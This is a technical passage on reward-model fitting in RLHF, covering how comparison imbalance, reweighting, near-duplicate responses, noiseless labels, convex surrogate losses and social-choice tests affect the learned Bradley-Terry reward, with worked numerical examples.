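Now go back to the one-feature class, where the rewards of A, B and C are θ, −θ and 0. Let labellers compare A with C k times for every comparison of B with A and of B with C. The first-order condition becomes

−2(0.731 − σ(−2θ)) + k(0.731 − σ(θ)) − (0.881 − σ(−θ)) = 0.

The left side is the gradient of the expected log-likelihood, up to a positive factor. Since the log-likelihood is concave, the best-fit θ has the same sign as the gradient at θ = 0. Every σ is 0.5 at θ = 0, so the gradient is 0.231k − 0.462 − 0.381. It is zero at k = 0.843/0.231, or about 3.65, and positive for any larger k.

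For k = 20, replacing σ(−t) with 1 − σ(t) and collecting terms gives

21σ(θ) + 2σ(2θ) = 15.278.

At θ = 0.63 the left side is 13.70 + 1.56 = 15.26, so the solution is just above 0.63. The other rows come from the same equation.

| Comparisons of A with C, per comparison of each other pair | Best-fit θ | Fitted order | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.43 | B, C, A | A and C |
| 2 | −0.22 | B, C, A | A and C |
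| 3.65 | 0 | all tied | none, but no order |
| 5 | 0.13 | A, C, B | B and A, B and C |
| 10 | 0.40 | A, C, B | B and A, B and C |
| 20 | 0.63 | A, C, B | B and A, B and C |

In the last row, the model ranks the best response last. It predicts that B beats C 35% of the time, although labellers choose B 88% of the time. Every row assumes the same labellers and unlimited data. Gopalan and colleagues use this kind of imbalance to prove that DPO can favor A and lower the average reward below the starting policy's.

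Such an imbalance can arise unintentionally, because developers often sample both responses in a pair from the same language model. Two common responses are then compared far more often than a common one and a rare one. If the language model produces A and C equally often, k is the ratio of A's frequency to B's, and the sign of θ flips once B makes up less than about 12% of responses. A reward model trained on these pairs would penalize B, the best response, because the language model rarely produces it.

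Balancing the counts doesn't solve the problem, because no θ gives the true order. Equal counts keep B first in this example, which may be all the developer needs, but this isn't guaranteed in other cases.

The weights on training data also strongly affect large reward models. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model with 9 billion parameters on a public preference dataset, then reweighted the same pairs and trained it again. They chose the weights by estimating how each pair affected the model's loss on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of good and bad responses. In its Hard pairs, the worse response is longer or more heavily formatted, and in its Easy pairs, the better response is. They aimed to improve performance on Hard pairs at the expense of Easy ones. Averaged over five runs, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on Hard pairs and fell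 from 87.6% to 73.6% on Easy pairs. It changed little on pairs with matching styles, from 70.6% to 69.1%.

This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of misspecification, because it weights labelled records, and a record in which the shorter response won can get more weight than one in which it lost. This changes the effective win rates as well as the comparison distribution, and would change the fitted reward even if the true reward were in the model class. To change only the comparison distribution, a developer needs weights that depend on the pair but not on which response won.

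### Reweighting towards the pairs that matter

If the answer depends on the comparison distribution, the natural choice is the distribution on which the developer will use the reward. Collecting new labels there is expensive. Importance weighting instead multiplies each existing comparison's loss by

(how often the pair occurs in use) / (how often it occurs in the data).

The denominator cancels the pair's frequency in the data, so the weighted average loss has the same expectation as an ordinary average over pairs from the target distribution. The weighted estimator therefore converges to the best fit in the class for the target distribution, though that fit may still rank some pairs in the wrong order. Ge and colleagues prove that in some misspecified problems the weighted estimator converges to this best fit while the ordinary MLE does not.

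Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply this to policy training. Labellers compare responses from an initial policy π₁, but training produces a new policy π whose responses look different. If both responses in each pair come from the same policy, the weight for responses a and b is

π(a)π(b) / (π₁(a)π₁(b)).

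The probability that a beats b is the same under both policies, so it cancels out of the weight. A developer who knows both policies can therefore calculate the weight without new labels.

Reweighting increases the variance of the estimate. Suppose we have the skewed dataset, with 2,000 comparisons of A with C and 100 of each other pair, and want the fit that equal counts would give. Each comparison of A with C gets a weight of 0.37, and each of the others gets 7.3. The weighted estimate centers on −0.43, as it should, but its standard error is 0.072, compared with 0.029 for an even split of 2,200 comparisons. The reweighted data are about as informative as 360 evenly split comparisons, because most of the weight falls on 200 of the labels.

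Ackermann and colleagues give a general bound. If W is the largest weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the weighted estimator's excess loss on the target is at most

4W·R + W·C·√(2 log(2/δ)/N),

where N is the number of comparisons, R measures the flexibility of the reward class at that sample size, and C is the largest loss that a single comparison can have. The second term shows the price most clearly, since doubling the largest weight takes four times as much data to offset. Ge and colleagues also need a cap on the weights for their analysis of the weighted estimator, though not for ordinary maximum likelihood. In a well-specified model, their bound for the weighted estimator is never better than the one for the MLE.

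For long responses the weights can be enormous, because each is a product of ratios over hundreds of tokens. Practitioners therefore flatten them, which lowers variance but adds some bias. In their language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues raise the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. They also use a mixture of the old and new distributions as the denominator of the ratio, which limits large weights further. The resulting weights are much closer to equal than the theoretical ones.

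This makes their results hard to interpret. On a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter model, a large reward model replaced human labellers and judged how often the policy's summaries beat reference summaries. Standard training won 62.9% of the time and their method won 73.6%, averaged over three runs. But their method also changes the penalty that keeps the policy near a reference policy, moving the reference forward after each stage. In a separate comparison with one run per method, standard training won 59.6%, the new penalty alone 67.5%, and the full method 71.7%. Refitting the reward model therefore accounts for at most about four of the twelve points gained, and one run per method is too few to confirm even that contribution.

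A toy experiment in the same paper gives cleaner evidence. The responses were points in a square, and the reward model was a network with only four hidden units. Policy training with the original reward model soon stalled, but refitting the model with unflattened importance weights brought the policy close to the optimum in three stages.

Importance weighting can't help with pairs that nobody compared, because it only reweights comparisons already in the dataset. The theory requires the old policy to give some probability to every response that the new policy can write. Language models satisfy this formally, since they give every string a positive probability, but a response that the old policy would write once in a billion samples won't be in the data. Its reward depends entirely on how the model class extrapolates. In the one-feature class, a developer who had only comparisons of A and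 C would get θ = 1 and hence a reward of −1 for B, the best response. Only labels on pairs that include B could correct this.

### Near-duplicate responses

Near-duplicate responses are a common reason that a dataset overweights some comparisons. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) studies what happens when someone adds a response almost identical to an existing one. The added response provides almost no new information about what labellers want, so it should hardly affect the fitted reward.

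When the model gives each response its own reward and labellers compare all pairs equally often, maximum likelihood with a penalty on large rewards ranks responses by average win rate, much like the Borda count in voting. This follows from the first-order condition, which requires each response's average observed win rate to equal the rate that the fitted model predicts, plus a term proportional to the response's fitted reward.

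Their counterexample has three responses, D, E and F, and three groups of labellers. The largest group (40%) ranks them D, E, F. The other two (30% each) rank them F, D, E and E, F, D. Each labeller's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model, but the groups have different rewards, so no single reward fits the pooled labels. The table shows how often each row's response beats each column's, counting a response as beating itself or its copy half the time.

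| Response | Against D | Against E | Against F | Sum | Sum after adding a copy of F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| E | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| F | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.91 |

D has the highest fitted reward at first. Adding a copy of F gives every response a second matchup against F, which helps E much more than D, so E moves into first place. If all labellers had shared a single Bradley-Terry reward, the copy would have affected the fitted rewards only through the penalty. A developer could merge exact copies before fitting, but that does not work for paraphrases.

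Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting each response by how much of the response space it represents. They treat each response as a point, such as a text embedding, and set its weight to the fraction of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. They multiply each comparison's loss by the product of its two responses' weights, and each response's penalty by its own weight. In their illustration, the space is a unit square with responses at three corners, weighted 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth response next to one of the outer corners gives that corner and its new neighbor a combined weight of 0.42, while the other two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24.

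This estimator is provably robust to approximate clones. Adding a response close enough to an existing one changes no fitted reward by more than any chosen tolerance. The proof assumes that each labeller's reward changes gradually across the space of responses and that the observed win rates equal the true ones. The change is at most a constant times the square root of the distance between the two responses. The constant depends on the dataset and grows when some response has a very small weight.

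The experiment uses the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions that focused on food, art or romance, and simulated three types of labeller with different interests. One dataset of 1,000 comparisons used these three topics, and another added restaurants as a near-copy of food. The standard estimator gave romance the highest average reward on the original data, but art the highest when restaurants were added. The weighted estimator gave each topic roughly the same reward on both datasets.

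This shows the problem can occur with real text and a neural network, but Procaccia and colleagues designed the topics and labellers to produce it, and they note that nobody knows how common it is in practice. The weights also approximate one particular target, the fit to all responses spread evenly over the space. In the main experiment that space was a cube in the embedding dimensions, and much of such a cube probably corresponds to nothing a language model would write. A developer who knows where in the space the reward will be used can choose a better target than an even spread.

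### Margin and connectivity

The choice of pairs also affects how quickly the estimator learns. Pukdee and colleagues identify two quantities that control this when the data lead towards a given target reward. The margin of a pair is the gap between its two target rewards. Connectivity measures how well the compared pairs determine the gaps that matter at test time. For two rewards f and g in the class, it is the smallest possible value of

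(average squared difference between their gaps on compared pairs) / (variance of f − g over test responses).

If connectivity is near zero, two reward functions can agree on almost all the pairs labellers compared and still disagree at test time. For a linear class, connectivity reduces to the smallest eigenvalue of a suitably scaled covariance matrix of feature differences.

When the class contains the target, the mean squared error in the fitted gaps is at most a constant times M/λ, where λ is the connectivity and M is a term that grows with the flexibility of the class and shrinks with the sample size. To turn this into a bound on accuracy, pick any threshold k. Reversing a pair with a margin of at least k takes an error of at least k, which by Markov's inequality has probability at most (mean squared error)/k². So, for some constant D,

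accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with margin at least k) − D·M/(k²λ).

A larger k reduces the second term but leaves fewer pairs in the first, and the bound holds for the best choice of k.

Their simulations support both parts. Spacing the target rewards evenly, without changing their order, made learning more accurate, especially with little data. When they varied how the losing responses were sampled, very easy or very hard losers gave low connectivity and poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Choosing losers to maximize connectivity helped when margins were large but made little difference when they were small.

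They also trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. They tested all the models on pairs from one of those datasets, UltraFeedback, which another reward model had relabelled.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
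| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Connectivity helps explain why SHP beats the two safety-focused datasets despite its smaller margins. But there are only four datasets, and their labellers may have preferred different things, which could account for some of the differences in accuracy.

Pukdee and colleagues avoid this complication in their theory and simulations by holding the target fixed. Whenever they change how losers are sampled, they adjust the winners so that the data still lead to the same reward. A developer with a misspecified class can't do this without knowing the target, and changing the pairs will usually change the best fit. In the one-feature example, if the three responses are equally common at test time, connectivity is 3 with equal counts. It is still 1.5 if labellers compare only A with C, because that pair alone determines θ. The estimator then converges quickly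 to a reward that ranks B last.

### Refitting under several weightings

A developer can test how much the choice of pairs matters by refitting the model with different weights on the pairs. *Models as Approximations II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) defines a parameter as well specified if its value does not depend on the distribution of the inputs, which for a reward model are the pairs. If the fit changes with the weights by more than chance would explain, the model is misspecified.

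Useful alternatives to the original weights include equal weight for each type of prompt, less weight for clusters of near-duplicates, and more weight for pairs whose responses resemble the current policy's. The weights should not depend on which response won, and their total should stay the same so that any penalty keeps its relative strength. After each refit, the developer counts how many pairs in a fixed set the reward model orders differently than the original fit did. Refitting on random resamples of the data with the original weights gives an estimate of how many changes noise alone would cause.

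For a linear reward model, reweighting the pairs along one feature at a time also helps. *maars* (2021) describes an R package that does this for ordinary regression. If the coefficient on length changes when pairs with large length differences count for more, the effect of length is probably not linear. If it changes when pairs with large differences in tone count for more, length and tone probably interact.

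The check can only detect problems that the data cover. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) points out that a wrong model can look well specified over a narrow range of inputs, so a dataset in which all responses have similar lengths will reveal little about length. A stable order can also be wrong. In the three-response example, moving from equal counts to two comparisons of A with C for every one of each other pair leaves the order unchanged, but the model wrongly ranks A below C both times. Moving from equal counts to 20 comparisons of A with C for every one of each other pair reverses the order of all three pairs.

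## Fitting labels that carry no noise, and what happens when they are not separable

In the examples so far, labellers sometimes chose the worse response, and the frequency of those choices determined the fitted reward gaps. A labeller who always chooses the response with the higher reward provides no such frequencies. If some reward in the class reproduces all of this labeller's choices, no finite reward maximises the likelihood. If none does, methods that treat the labels as exact may return no answer.

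### Separable data and infinite rewards

Data are separable when some reward in the class agrees with every label. For example, suppose A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, the class allows any reward for each, and every pair gets one noiseless label. The true rewards give an average loss of 0.251. Multiplying them by 5 lowers the loss to 0.0045, and multiplying them by 10 lowers it to 0.00003. Scaling them up further always lowers the loss, so an optimizer without a penalty on large rewards never reaches a best fit.

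Rewards can diverge even when some labels are noisy. If B beats A in seven of ten comparisons and both beat C every time, the fitted gap between B and A settles at log(7/3), about 0.85, while C's reward falls without limit.

For a class that gives each response its own reward, Ernst Zermelo and later Lester Ford found the exact condition under which the MLE is finite and unique, once a convention fixes the additive constant. Bong and Rinaldo (2022) state two equivalent forms of this condition in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*. The first is that for every division of the responses into two groups, some response in each group has beaten some response in the other. The second is that a chain of wins leads from every response to every other. Noiseless labels always violate the condition because the response with the highest reward never loses.

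With noisy labels, the condition usually holds. Bong and Rinaldo prove that, for d responses and n comparisons, it fails with probability at most 2/√d if the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix is at least 2 log(d)/n. That eigenvalue is large when the comparisons connect the responses well and few outcomes are nearly certain. For 100 responses whose rewards span 2 units, comparing every pair once (4,950 comparisons) meets this requirement. The bound on the probability of failure is then 20%, which is very cautious, since even the best response has well under a one in 100,000 chance of winning all 99 of its comparisons.

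With 4,096 features and fewer comparisons than that, a linear class can fit any set of labels, even random ones, as long as the feature differences are linearly independent. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that random labels are separable about half the time when there are twice as many comparisons as features, here 8,192. A perfect fit to a small dataset is therefore weak evidence that the labels are noiseless or that the class contains the true reward.

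The usual remedy is to penalize large rewards or weights. Fang and colleagues note that this guarantees a unique finite solution whatever the outcomes. The penalty then determines everything about the fitted rewards except their order. Suppose we add τ/2 times the sum of squared rewards to the total loss on the three noiseless comparisons.

| Penalty strength τ | Fitted gap between B and A | Predicted chance that B beats A |
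|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 85.3% |
| 0.01 | 3.39 | 96.7% |
| 0.001 | 5.25 | 99.5% |

In every row, the gap between B and A equals the gap between A and C. True rewards of 1, 50 and 0 would give the same fit. The equal spacing comes from the penalty. As the penalty weakens, the smallest gap contributes most of the loss, so the fit approaches the reward that makes the smallest gap as large as possible for a given total size.

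Collecting ten times as many of the same labels has the same effect as dividing τ by ten. Stopping the optimizer early also keeps the rewards finite, and the number of training steps then sets their scale. A developer who trains a policy on these rewards has therefore chosen the strength of the preferences through a training setting, perhaps without realizing it.

### Treating noiseless labels as constraints

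A noiseless label rules out every parameter that ranks its pair the other way. The logistic loss only penalizes the wrong ranking and does not exclude those parameters. Jourdan and colleagues show how much treating the labels as constraints can improve estimation. In their setting, both the responses and the labels depend on one unknown parameter θ*. Each response is drawn at random from a distribution with parameter θ*, and the labeller always prefers the response with the higher probability density.

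The simplest case is a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean. The response closer to the mean has the higher density. If the labeller prefers 0.2 to 1.0, the mean must be below their midpoint, 0.6. Each pair places the mean on one side of its midpoint. After n pairs, the feasible set is the set of means that rank every pair correctly, which is the interval between the nearest midpoints on either side of the true mean.

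This interval shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of midpoints. The midpoints are normally distributed around the true mean with variance 1/2, so their density at the mean is about 0.564. The chance that a given midpoint falls within a small distance ε above the mean is therefore about 0.564ε, and the chance that none of the n midpoints does is about e^(−0.564nε). This makes the average distance from the mean to the nearest midpoint about 1.77/n on each side.

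| Pairs | Standard error of the sample mean | Average distance to each end of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.071 | 0.018 |
| 10,000 | 0.0071 | 0.00018 |

When averaging, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n because the random errors only partly cancel. The ends of the interval depend instead on the closest of n random midpoints, whose distance shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

Any member of the feasible set can serve as an estimate, but Jourdan and colleagues recommend the one that maximizes the likelihood of the responses. For normal distributions with known covariance, this restricted MLE is the point in the set closest to the sample mean, with distance scaled by the covariance. Because the set is convex and contains the true mean, the restricted MLE is never further from the true mean, in that distance, than the sample mean is. The estimator that adds a logistic preference term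 to the likelihood keeps the slower 1/√n rate, even when it is consistent under noiseless labels.

For a single parameter, their theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ every member of the feasible set is within

(A/n) log(2/δ) + (C/n²) log²(2/δ)

of θ*, once n is large enough. A and C are constants that depend on the distribution. For a normal distribution in d dimensions, the error is of order d^(3/2)/n, up to logarithmic factors, once n is much larger than d². They also prove that no estimator can improve on the 1/n rate in the worst case, although their upper and lower bounds differ in how they depend on the dimension.

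### What the fast rate requires

The theorem assumes that the labels are exact, that the class contains θ*, and that the responses come from the distribution with parameter θ*. It also needs several geometric conditions. Every wrong parameter must disagree with θ* on a positive share of pairs. For every direction away from θ*, some pairs must rule out moving in that direction, and pairs whose constraints pass arbitrarily close to θ* must occur with positive density. Each constraint must also exclude every parameter that its linear approximation excludes.

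Normal and Laplace distributions meet these conditions, but some simple distributions, such as the exponential, do not. The exponential density falls as the value rises, whatever the rate parameter, so every rate gives the same preferences and the labels contain no information about the rate.

Another counterexample resembles DPO, which measures reward relative to a reference policy. If the labeller compares log-densities relative to a known normal distribution with mean θ₀, the labels depend only on the direction from θ₀ to θ*. Doubling the distance from θ₀ to θ* would leave every label unchanged, so no number of labels can determine that distance.

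The rate also requires a continuous supply of new comparisons. With only three responses, noiseless labels reveal only their order, however often labellers repeat the comparisons. For the same reason, Jourdan and colleagues expect the gain to diminish for distributions over a few outcomes. They relate their setting to training in rounds, where labellers compare responses from the latest model, but they do not propose the restricted MLE for training real language models.

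Their simulations used normal distributions with up to 10,000 pairs. In one dimension, over 1,000 runs, the errors of the constrained estimators fell as 1/n, while those of the sample mean and the logistic estimators fell as 1/√n. Replacing the logistic loss with other smooth or convex losses, such as hinge and exponential, made little difference. In 20 dimensions, an arbitrary member of the feasible set did poorly with few pairs because the set was still large. The restricted MLE remained the best of the main estimators at every sample size.

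A central point in the set sometimes does better than the restricted MLE. In one dimension, the center of the interval did better by a constant factor, because the restricted MLE tends to lie at one end. In higher dimensions, a central point did better only when there were many pairs relative to the dimension.

*Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (Jourdan and Flammarion, 2026) extends the result to labels that mark single responses as good or bad. The paper also shows that if the share of responses on which θ and θ* disagree grows like the distance between them raised to the power κ, the error falls as n^(−1/κ), up to logarithmic factors. The fast rate is the case κ = 1, where any small change in the parameter changes a proportionate share of labels.

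### When no parameter satisfies every label

The restricted MLE exists only if the feasible set is nonempty. Suppose the true mean is 0 but the developer allows only means from 0.5 to 2. If a pair's midpoint falls between 0 and 0.5, its label implies that the mean is below the midpoint, which rules out every allowed mean. Midpoints follow a normal distribution with variance 1/2, so each pair has a 26% chance of emptying the feasible set. The probability that the set is still nonempty after ten pairs is 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%.

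If the error in the class is smaller, with allowed means starting at 0.05, each pair has only a 2.8% chance of emptying the feasible set. The set is still nonempty after ten pairs about 75% of the time and after 100 pairs about 6% of the time. The number of pairs needed to empty the set is inversely proportional to the error in the class, so the set tends to become empty at about the sample size where its precision would have matched that error.

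Noise has a similar effect when the class is correct. If one of the n labels is wrong, the set is empty unless that label belongs to one of the two midpoints nearest the true mean, in which case the set excludes the true mean but is not empty.

A wrong assumption about how labellers judge responses can also empty the set. Jourdan and Flammarion consider a labeller who calls a response good if its log-density exceeds some threshold. If the developer assumes the wrong threshold, the constraints eventually exclude the true parameter. Suppose responses follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and labellers accept the half that lie within 0.674 of the mean, but the developer assumes a cutoff of 0.8. Labellers reject the roughly 7.6% of responses that fall between the two cutoffs, and each of these rejections excludes the true mean because the developer's model would have accepted the response.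 After 50 responses, the probability that the true mean is still in the set is 2%.

Pairing each good response with each bad one avoids this error, because the good response must have the higher density whatever the threshold. For normal and Laplace distributions, these derived comparisons keep the fast rate. They don't protect against a class that omits the truth or against mistaken labels, and Jourdan and Flammarion leave open how the rate degrades with noise. Hard ordering constraints on a reward model, such as those from social choice, are likewise usable only if some reward in the class satisfies all of them.

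### Trading likelihood against misranked pairs

In an appendix, Jourdan and colleagues propose a repair for classes that omit the truth. Instead of requiring every label to hold, the estimator minimizes

(negative log-likelihood of the responses) + λ · (number of misranked pairs).

The second term is the 0-1 loss, and λ > 0 sets the penalty for each misranked pair. The estimator's objective is defined even when the feasible set is empty. The paper reports no experiments with this estimator.

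Under regularity conditions, the estimator converges to a parameter that minimizes the sum of the KL divergence from the true distribution and λ times the probability of misranking a pair. When the model class does not contain the true distribution, this parameter is a compromise between the two terms and may minimize neither one alone.

For normal distributions with known covariance, however, λ has no effect on the limit, because the KL divergence and the misranking probability both depend only on the distance from the true mean and increase with it. With a true mean of 0 and allowed means from 0.5 to 2, the limit is 0.5 for every λ. Clipping the sample mean to the allowed range gives the same limit without using the labels, and with ten pairs it returns exactly 0.5 about 99% of the time.

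The choice of λ matters when the family of distributions has the wrong shape. Suppose the responses follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that labellers always prefer the smaller value, while the developer fits a normal distribution with variance 1. Maximizing likelihood alone gives a fitted mean of 1. The fitted model then ranks the response closer to 1 higher, so it misranks every pair whose midpoint is below 1. Minimizing the expected value of the combined objective gives the following limits.

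| λ | Fitted mean | Share of pairs misranked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 59% |
| 1 | 0.65 | 37% |
| 5 | 0.11 | 2% |

The first fit describes where the responses lie but ranks them worse than chance. The last fit ranks them almost perfectly but gets their average badly wrong. A developer has to choose λ based on whether describing where the responses lie or ranking them matters more.

The estimator may be difficult to compute. The number of misranked pairs changes in jumps as θ moves, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent can't reduce it. With one parameter, sorting the midpoints and checking each interval between them finds the minimum. With many parameters, the number of regions to check grows rapidly, and finding a linear rule with the fewest errors is NP-hard in general. No known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, though particular datasets may be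 easier. If the data are separable and the constraints are linear, linear programming finds a feasible point efficiently.

The fast rate is also unproven for this estimator. The original proof bounds how far one can move from θ* before violating a label, which assumes that θ* satisfies every label. When the class omits θ*, the estimator's limit may lie on the edge of the class, and Jourdan and colleagues say that a proof would need finer arguments about the directions that lead from there into the class.

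If the limit lies inside the class, the rate may be slower than 1/√n. In the exponential example, moving the fitted mean a small distance t from its limit changes the ranking of on the order of nt pairs. Random variation in that number is of order √(nt), while the expected objective rises by only about nt². The two are comparable when t is of order n^(−1/3). This heuristic calculation suggests that reducing the error tenfold would take a thousand times as many pairs.

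### Minimizing logistic loss does not minimize errors

The logistic loss is much easier to optimize than the 0-1 loss. For linear rewards it is convex, and on data that aren't separable it usually has a finite minimum. Learning theorists call such a replacement for the 0-1 loss a surrogate. The question is whether the reward that minimizes the surrogate also misranks few pairs.

Return to the class in which A, B and C have rewards θ, −θ and 0, and suppose the labels are noiseless. Labellers compare A with B twice, B with C twice, and A with C five times. B wins all four of its comparisons, and A beats C all five times. The data are not separable, since no θ in this class gives the true order. The logistic fit solves

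4σ(2θ) + 7σ(θ) = 5,

which gives θ ≈ −0.13. This ranks the responses B, C, A and misranks all five comparisons of A with C. Any positive θ would misrank only the four comparisons that involve B.

The two losses disagree because each comparison of A with B has double weight in the logistic gradient near θ = 0, as in the earlier fits. If labellers compare A with C k times for every comparison of each other pair, the 0-1 loss is lower for positive θ once k exceeds 2, but the logistic fit gives a positive θ only when k exceeds 3. The example uses k = 2.5, which is between these thresholds.

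The positive θ makes fewer errors on the dataset than the logistic fit, but it is not a better reward. It ranks B, the best response, last, and it reverses two of the three distinct pairs, while the logistic fit reverses one. Like the logistic loss, the 0-1 loss depends on the comparison distribution.

### What convex losses can guarantee

Many textbook results that seem to justify the logistic loss for ranking concern Bayes-consistency. *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (2024) defines this as a guarantee that minimizing the surrogate over all measurable functions eventually minimizes the target loss too. The logistic loss has this property, but the guarantee does not cover a developer who minimizes over a restricted class.

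Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, show that the guarantee can fail badly for linear classifiers. For any convex loss and any small error rate, they construct data on which some linear rule achieves that error rate, but the linear rule with the lowest loss misclassifies almost every example.

Their construction can easily be adapted to comparisons. Suppose a reward model has one feature, length, measured in units of 500 words. In 90% of comparisons the responses differ by 50 words, and labellers choose the longer one. In the other 10% they differ by 500 words, and labellers choose the shorter one. These labellers like a little extra detail and dislike padding. A positive weight on length misranks only 10% of comparisons.

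Near a weight of zero, the small differences push the weight up in proportion to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the large ones push it down in proportion to 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Logistic regression therefore fits a weight of about −0.18, which misranks 90% of comparisons. The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, gives a weight of −1 and misranks the same comparisons.

Ben-David and colleagues prove a more useful guarantee for cases where a good rule exists with a clear margin. Suppose the features have size at most 1, and some rule with weights of size at most W ranks all but a fraction ν of the comparisons correctly with a margin of at least 1. The hinge-loss minimizer then misranks at most a fraction (W + 1)ν of the comparisons. No convex loss can guarantee a fraction much below half of this. For large W, their lower bounds grow in proportion to W for the hinge and logistic losses, and exponentially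 for the exponential loss.

In the length example, the good rule needs a weight of 10 to produce a gap of 1 on the 50-word differences. The bound is then 11 × 0.1, or 110%, which guarantees nothing. If those differences were 250 words, a weight of 2 would be enough, and the bound would be 3 × 0.1, or 30%.

More recent work gives bounds for a specific class H, called H-consistency bounds. They limit the excess error in terms of the excess surrogate loss, with a term called the minimizability gap added to each side. This gap is the lowest average loss that a single function in the class can achieve, minus the average of the lowest losses achievable on each input separately. In the example with nine comparisons, some θ makes the logistic loss on any single pair arbitrarily small, but the best single θ has an average loss of 0.689. The minimizability gap is therefore 0.689, almost the loss of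 0.693 from predicting 50% every time. With a gap this large, minimizing the logistic loss exactly guarantees very little about the number of errors.

Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, prove that no H-consistency bound that holds for all distributions gives any guarantee about ranking error when some pairs have almost equal rewards under every member of the class. Near-synonyms are the typical case. The result applies to classes that contain the zero reward and can rank any single pair correctly.

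The proof puts all the data on one such pair. If no reward in the class can separate the two responses by more than 0.01, the lowest possible logistic loss is 0.688, and a reward that reverses the pair has a loss of 0.698. An optimizer that stops within 0.01 of the minimum can therefore misrank every comparison.

The result is limited, because the exact minimizer would rank that pair correctly and misranking near-synonyms usually does little harm. For a linear class, the condition also requires a limit on the weights, because without one a large enough weight can separate any two responses with different features. Mohri and Zhong recommend requiring a margin between the two scores, which is one of several possible changes to the loss.

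The most damaging examples depend on unusual data, and a class that gets the probabilities wrong can still contain a reward that ranks every pair correctly. *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning* (2021) calls a class R-misspecified only if it cannot match the best possible classifier. The careless labeller from earlier does not cause R-misspecification when the class allows any three rewards, and the logistic fit recovered the right order in that case.

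The distribution of the features also matters. *Classification as Direction Recovery* (2022) reports simulations in which misspecified models made more errors than the best possible classifier when the features were correlated. *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization* (Talwar, 2020) shows that minimizing a surrogate loss gives negligible error on the correctly labelled examples if a linear rule separates them with a modest margin and each class has a roughly round, single-peaked distribution. This holds even when an adversary mislabels a constant fraction of the data. The length example does not meet these conditions, because its differences form separate clusters and no linear rule fits them all.

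## Checking that the fit respects unanimous and majority preferences

Counting misranked comparisons treats every error alike, but an error is harder to excuse when the fitted reward contradicts every labeller, because nobody's preferences justify it. Social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, provides two tests for this kind of failure. Pareto optimality, or unanimity, requires the fitted reward to rank A above B whenever every labeller prefers A to B. Pairwise majority consistency requires the fitted reward to agree with the majority on every pair whenever some reward in the class does.

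Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a class with a separate reward for every response passes the unanimity test, because the fit orders responses by their average win rate. Such a class can still fail the majority test. A restricted class can fail both tests, even when it contains every labeller's own reward.

### Pooling labellers who disagree

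*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies labellers who each have their own linear reward over known features. (Luise Ge is not the Ge of the earlier result on covariate shift.) Each labeller compares every pair of responses without noise, and the developer fits one linear reward to all the labellers' comparisons. Since every pair is compared equally often, uneven comparison counts can't cause the failures.

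The theorem covers any fit that minimizes a sum of losses on reward gaps, provided the loss is either convex and nondecreasing, or strictly convex, and is lower at some gap than at a gap of zero. The logistic, hinge and exponential losses meet these conditions. For every such loss, there is a set of responses and labellers for which the fit fails both the unanimity test and the majority test.

Four responses are enough to show this for the Bradley-Terry model. The example below uses rounder numbers than a construction in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026). In it, two thirds of labellers care only about helpfulness, and one third care only about harmlessness.

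| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| K | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| L | 1 | −2 | 0.41 |
| M | 4 | −5 | 0.87 |

The larger group ranks the responses M, L, K, J from best to worst, and the smaller group ranks them K, J, L, M. Everyone prefers K to J. When all six pairs are equally common, the fitted weights are about −0.10 on helpfulness and −0.26 on harmlessness. Both weights are negative, although no labeller dislikes either quality. The fitted model ranks J above K, which violates the unanimous preference. It also fails the majority test, because a reward equal to helpfulness would have matched the majority on every pair.

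The weights are negative because the labels don't record how much better one response is than another. M beats each of the other responses two thirds of the time, and L beats J and K equally often, but these frequencies don't show that M is four times as helpful as L. A positive weight on helpfulness alone would give M four times L's reward, while the best fit gives it roughly twice. In this dataset, two negative weights match the frequencies more closely. The comparison of K with J favors positive weights, but the two responses are so similar that it has little effect on the fit. If K's advantage over J were more than about 0.12 on each feature, the model would rank them correctly.

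The gap between J and K is tiny, so this mistake would do little harm. But a linear reward makes the same mistake on larger differences in the same direction. If a new response is one unit more helpful and one unit more harmless than another, the model gives it a reward 0.36 lower and predicts that 41% of labellers will prefer it, when all of them would.

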